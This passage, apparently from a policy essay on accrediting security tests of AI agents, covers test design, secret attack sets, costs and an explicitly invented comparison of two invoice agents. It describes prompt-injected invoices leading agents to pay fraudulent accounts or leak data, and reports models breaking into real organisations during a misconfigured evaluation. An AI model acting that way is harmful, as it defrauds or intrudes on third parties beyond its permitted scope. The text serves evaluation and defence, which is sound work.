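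The organiser should sometimes submit the agent under an ordinary customer's name, so that the laboratory does not assign its best people to the test. Applying this kind of proficiency testing to AI agents is an inference, though Brundage and colleagues come close to suggesting it. They propose accreditation for AI auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements, and want funders to pay for public analysis of audit quality.

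### Recognition across borders

A supplier that sells in ten countries will not want a separate assessment for each. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes countries' rules overlap and agree. It reports that companies are unsure which AI rules and standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Its plan for standards bodies would use certification and assurance as a "unifying layer".

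The Common Criteria shows that countries can recognise each other's security certificates, but they tend to stop trusting foreign laboratories when the stakes are higher. Members of the worldwide arrangement recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, the second-lowest level, or for profiles that they developed together.

For AI agents, governments could recognise each other's measurements without accepting each other's verdicts. If a German laboratory finds that 2% of attacks succeed, Singapore could accept the figure and still set its own limit at 1%. Both countries would have to use the same profile, partner systems and proficiency tests, and a result that lapsed in one would have to lapse in the other. However, other governments may hesitate to adopt NIST's profiles because NIST describes its agent initiative partly as a means of "cementing U.S. dominance".

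### Keeping the attacks inside the laboratory

Security tests of AI can harm third parties. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's co-founder.

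In October 2026, three American agencies (CISA, the NSA and NIST) issued voluntary advice on preventing and handling such incidents, called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, discarding machines after one use, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. It also says testers should be able to stop an agent quickly and should expect it to find any mistake in the setup. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should assess the risks in advance and start only when their leadership is satisfied.

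A laboratory testing an invoice agent would need an imitation bank, an imitation mail server and account numbers that belong to nobody. Before the first attack, someone should try to reach outside systems from the test machine to confirm that it can't. The laboratory, the supplier and any contractor should also agree in writing on who is responsible for the connection, since a misunderstanding between them can defeat good technical controls.

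The specification needs its own definition of an incident. The agencies' definition covers actions nobody instructed, and treats anything caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so it might not count a case where a laboratory's malicious invoice made an agent email a real company. An assessor should count any contact with an outside system, whatever caused it, and the laboratory should tell the people affected.

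### Objections to the specification

Suppliers will train for the test if they know the attacks, so the laboratory should keep some of them secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on hidden data with common scoring, though its first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scale AI also withheld the data for a chemistry test it developed with NIST's AI centre. One of its executives told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A laboratory could use public and secret attacks of similar difficulty and report the failure rate for each. An agent that fails 1% of the public attacks and 9% of the secret ones has probably been trained on the public ones.

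Nobody outside the laboratory can reproduce a test that uses secret attacks. American government testing illustrates the problem. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without such documents, outsiders can't judge whether two developers faced the same test.

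To reduce this conflict, the laboratory could publish a code calculated from its file of attacks, so that others would notice if it later changed the file. A second laboratory could rerun a sample of the attacks in confidence, and both could publish the attacks once they retire them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

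*Cost* is harder to solve. Suppose a full assessment costs €60,000, a short test after an update costs €3,000, and the supplier updates its agent every month. Twelve full assessments would cost €720,000 a year, while one full assessment and eleven short tests would cost €93,000. The second option comes to about €47 per customer for a supplier with 2,000 customers, but €4,650 for one with 20. Public money could pay for the partner systems and scenarios, which every supplier needs. A small supplier could also buy a smaller test with wider uncertainty intervals. The laboratory should then make fewer attempts in each scenario instead of dropping scenarios, since variation between scenarios is often the larger source of uncertainty.

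Standards age quickly, and the slow progress of NIST's agent overlays is not encouraging. The specification could separate the parts that change slowly, such as the boundary and the rules for payments, from the collection of attacks, which experts could update every quarter. New attacks would make old and new results hard to compare, so a laboratory could keep one agent unchanged and test it against each new collection. If that agent's failure rate rises from 4% to 8%, the new attacks are probably harder to resist, and a supplier whose rate has also doubled has not necessarily got worse. This correction is rough, because new attacks may affect some agents more than others.

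The report should give a separate result for each kind of harm and no total. Averaging the results for fraud and data leaks would hide which of them an agent is bad at preventing, and the buyer may care much more about one than the other.

### Two agents and one invented report

The following report is invented. No laboratory has tested these agents, which do not exist.

An accredited laboratory assigned by the scheme tested both agents in March 2027 with the same email, database and payment tools. The attacker could only send emails. For each kind of harm, the laboratory made 50 different attempts in each of 24 scenarios, or 1,200 per agent. Programs checked whether money had reached the wrong account and whether fake customer records from the database had reached the attacker.

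| Invented result | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the wrong account, default settings | 6.0% (3.4–8.6%) | 2.0% (0.7–3.3%) |
| Scenarios with at least one such payment | 15 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Paid the wrong account when a second person must approve new accounts | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Sent accounting data to the attacker | 1.5% (0.5–2.5%) | 4.5% (2.4–6.6%) |
| Handled legitimate invoices correctly | 96% | 95% |
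| Model updates | Customer chooses when | Automatic, without notice |
| Results lapse after | New model, tool or permission | New model, tool or permission |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that allow for differences between scenarios. With default settings, Supplier B's agent resists payment fraud better, by 4.0 percentage points (1.6 to 6.4), and Supplier A's protects data better, by 3.0 points (0.9 to 5.1).

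To choose between the suppliers, the invoice company has to decide how much each harm would cost. Suppose it expects 50 well-made attempts a year to cause each harm, and a fraudulent payment costs €8,400. The company would lose €25,200 a year to fraud with Supplier A's agent and €8,400 with Supplier B's, a difference of €16,800. Supplier B's agent would also cause an average of 2.25 data leaks a year and Supplier A's 0.75, a difference of 1.5 leaks. Supplier B is therefore cheaper only if a leak costs less than €11,200.

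The company can also require a second person to approve new accounts. With that control in place, neither agent paid the wrong account in the test, so Supplier A's agent is the better choice however much a leak costs. Supplier A's customers can also wait for a new test before they accept a new model, whereas Supplier B's result could stop being valid overnight without the company knowing.

The zeros in the table call for caution because even if no attack succeeds in 24 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 12% of similar ones. In the test, the person approving new accounts also rejected every account that was not in the company's records. An accountant with many approvals to get through may be less careful.

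The company cannot use the report to predict how many criminals will attack it, or whether somebody will later invent a better attack. The report does not cover the customer database that the sales department may connect next year, or how Supplier A manages updates and reported flaws. To learn how Supplier A manages these, the company would have to read the audit reports behind Supplier A's two ISO/IEC certificates, if Supplier A agrees to share them.
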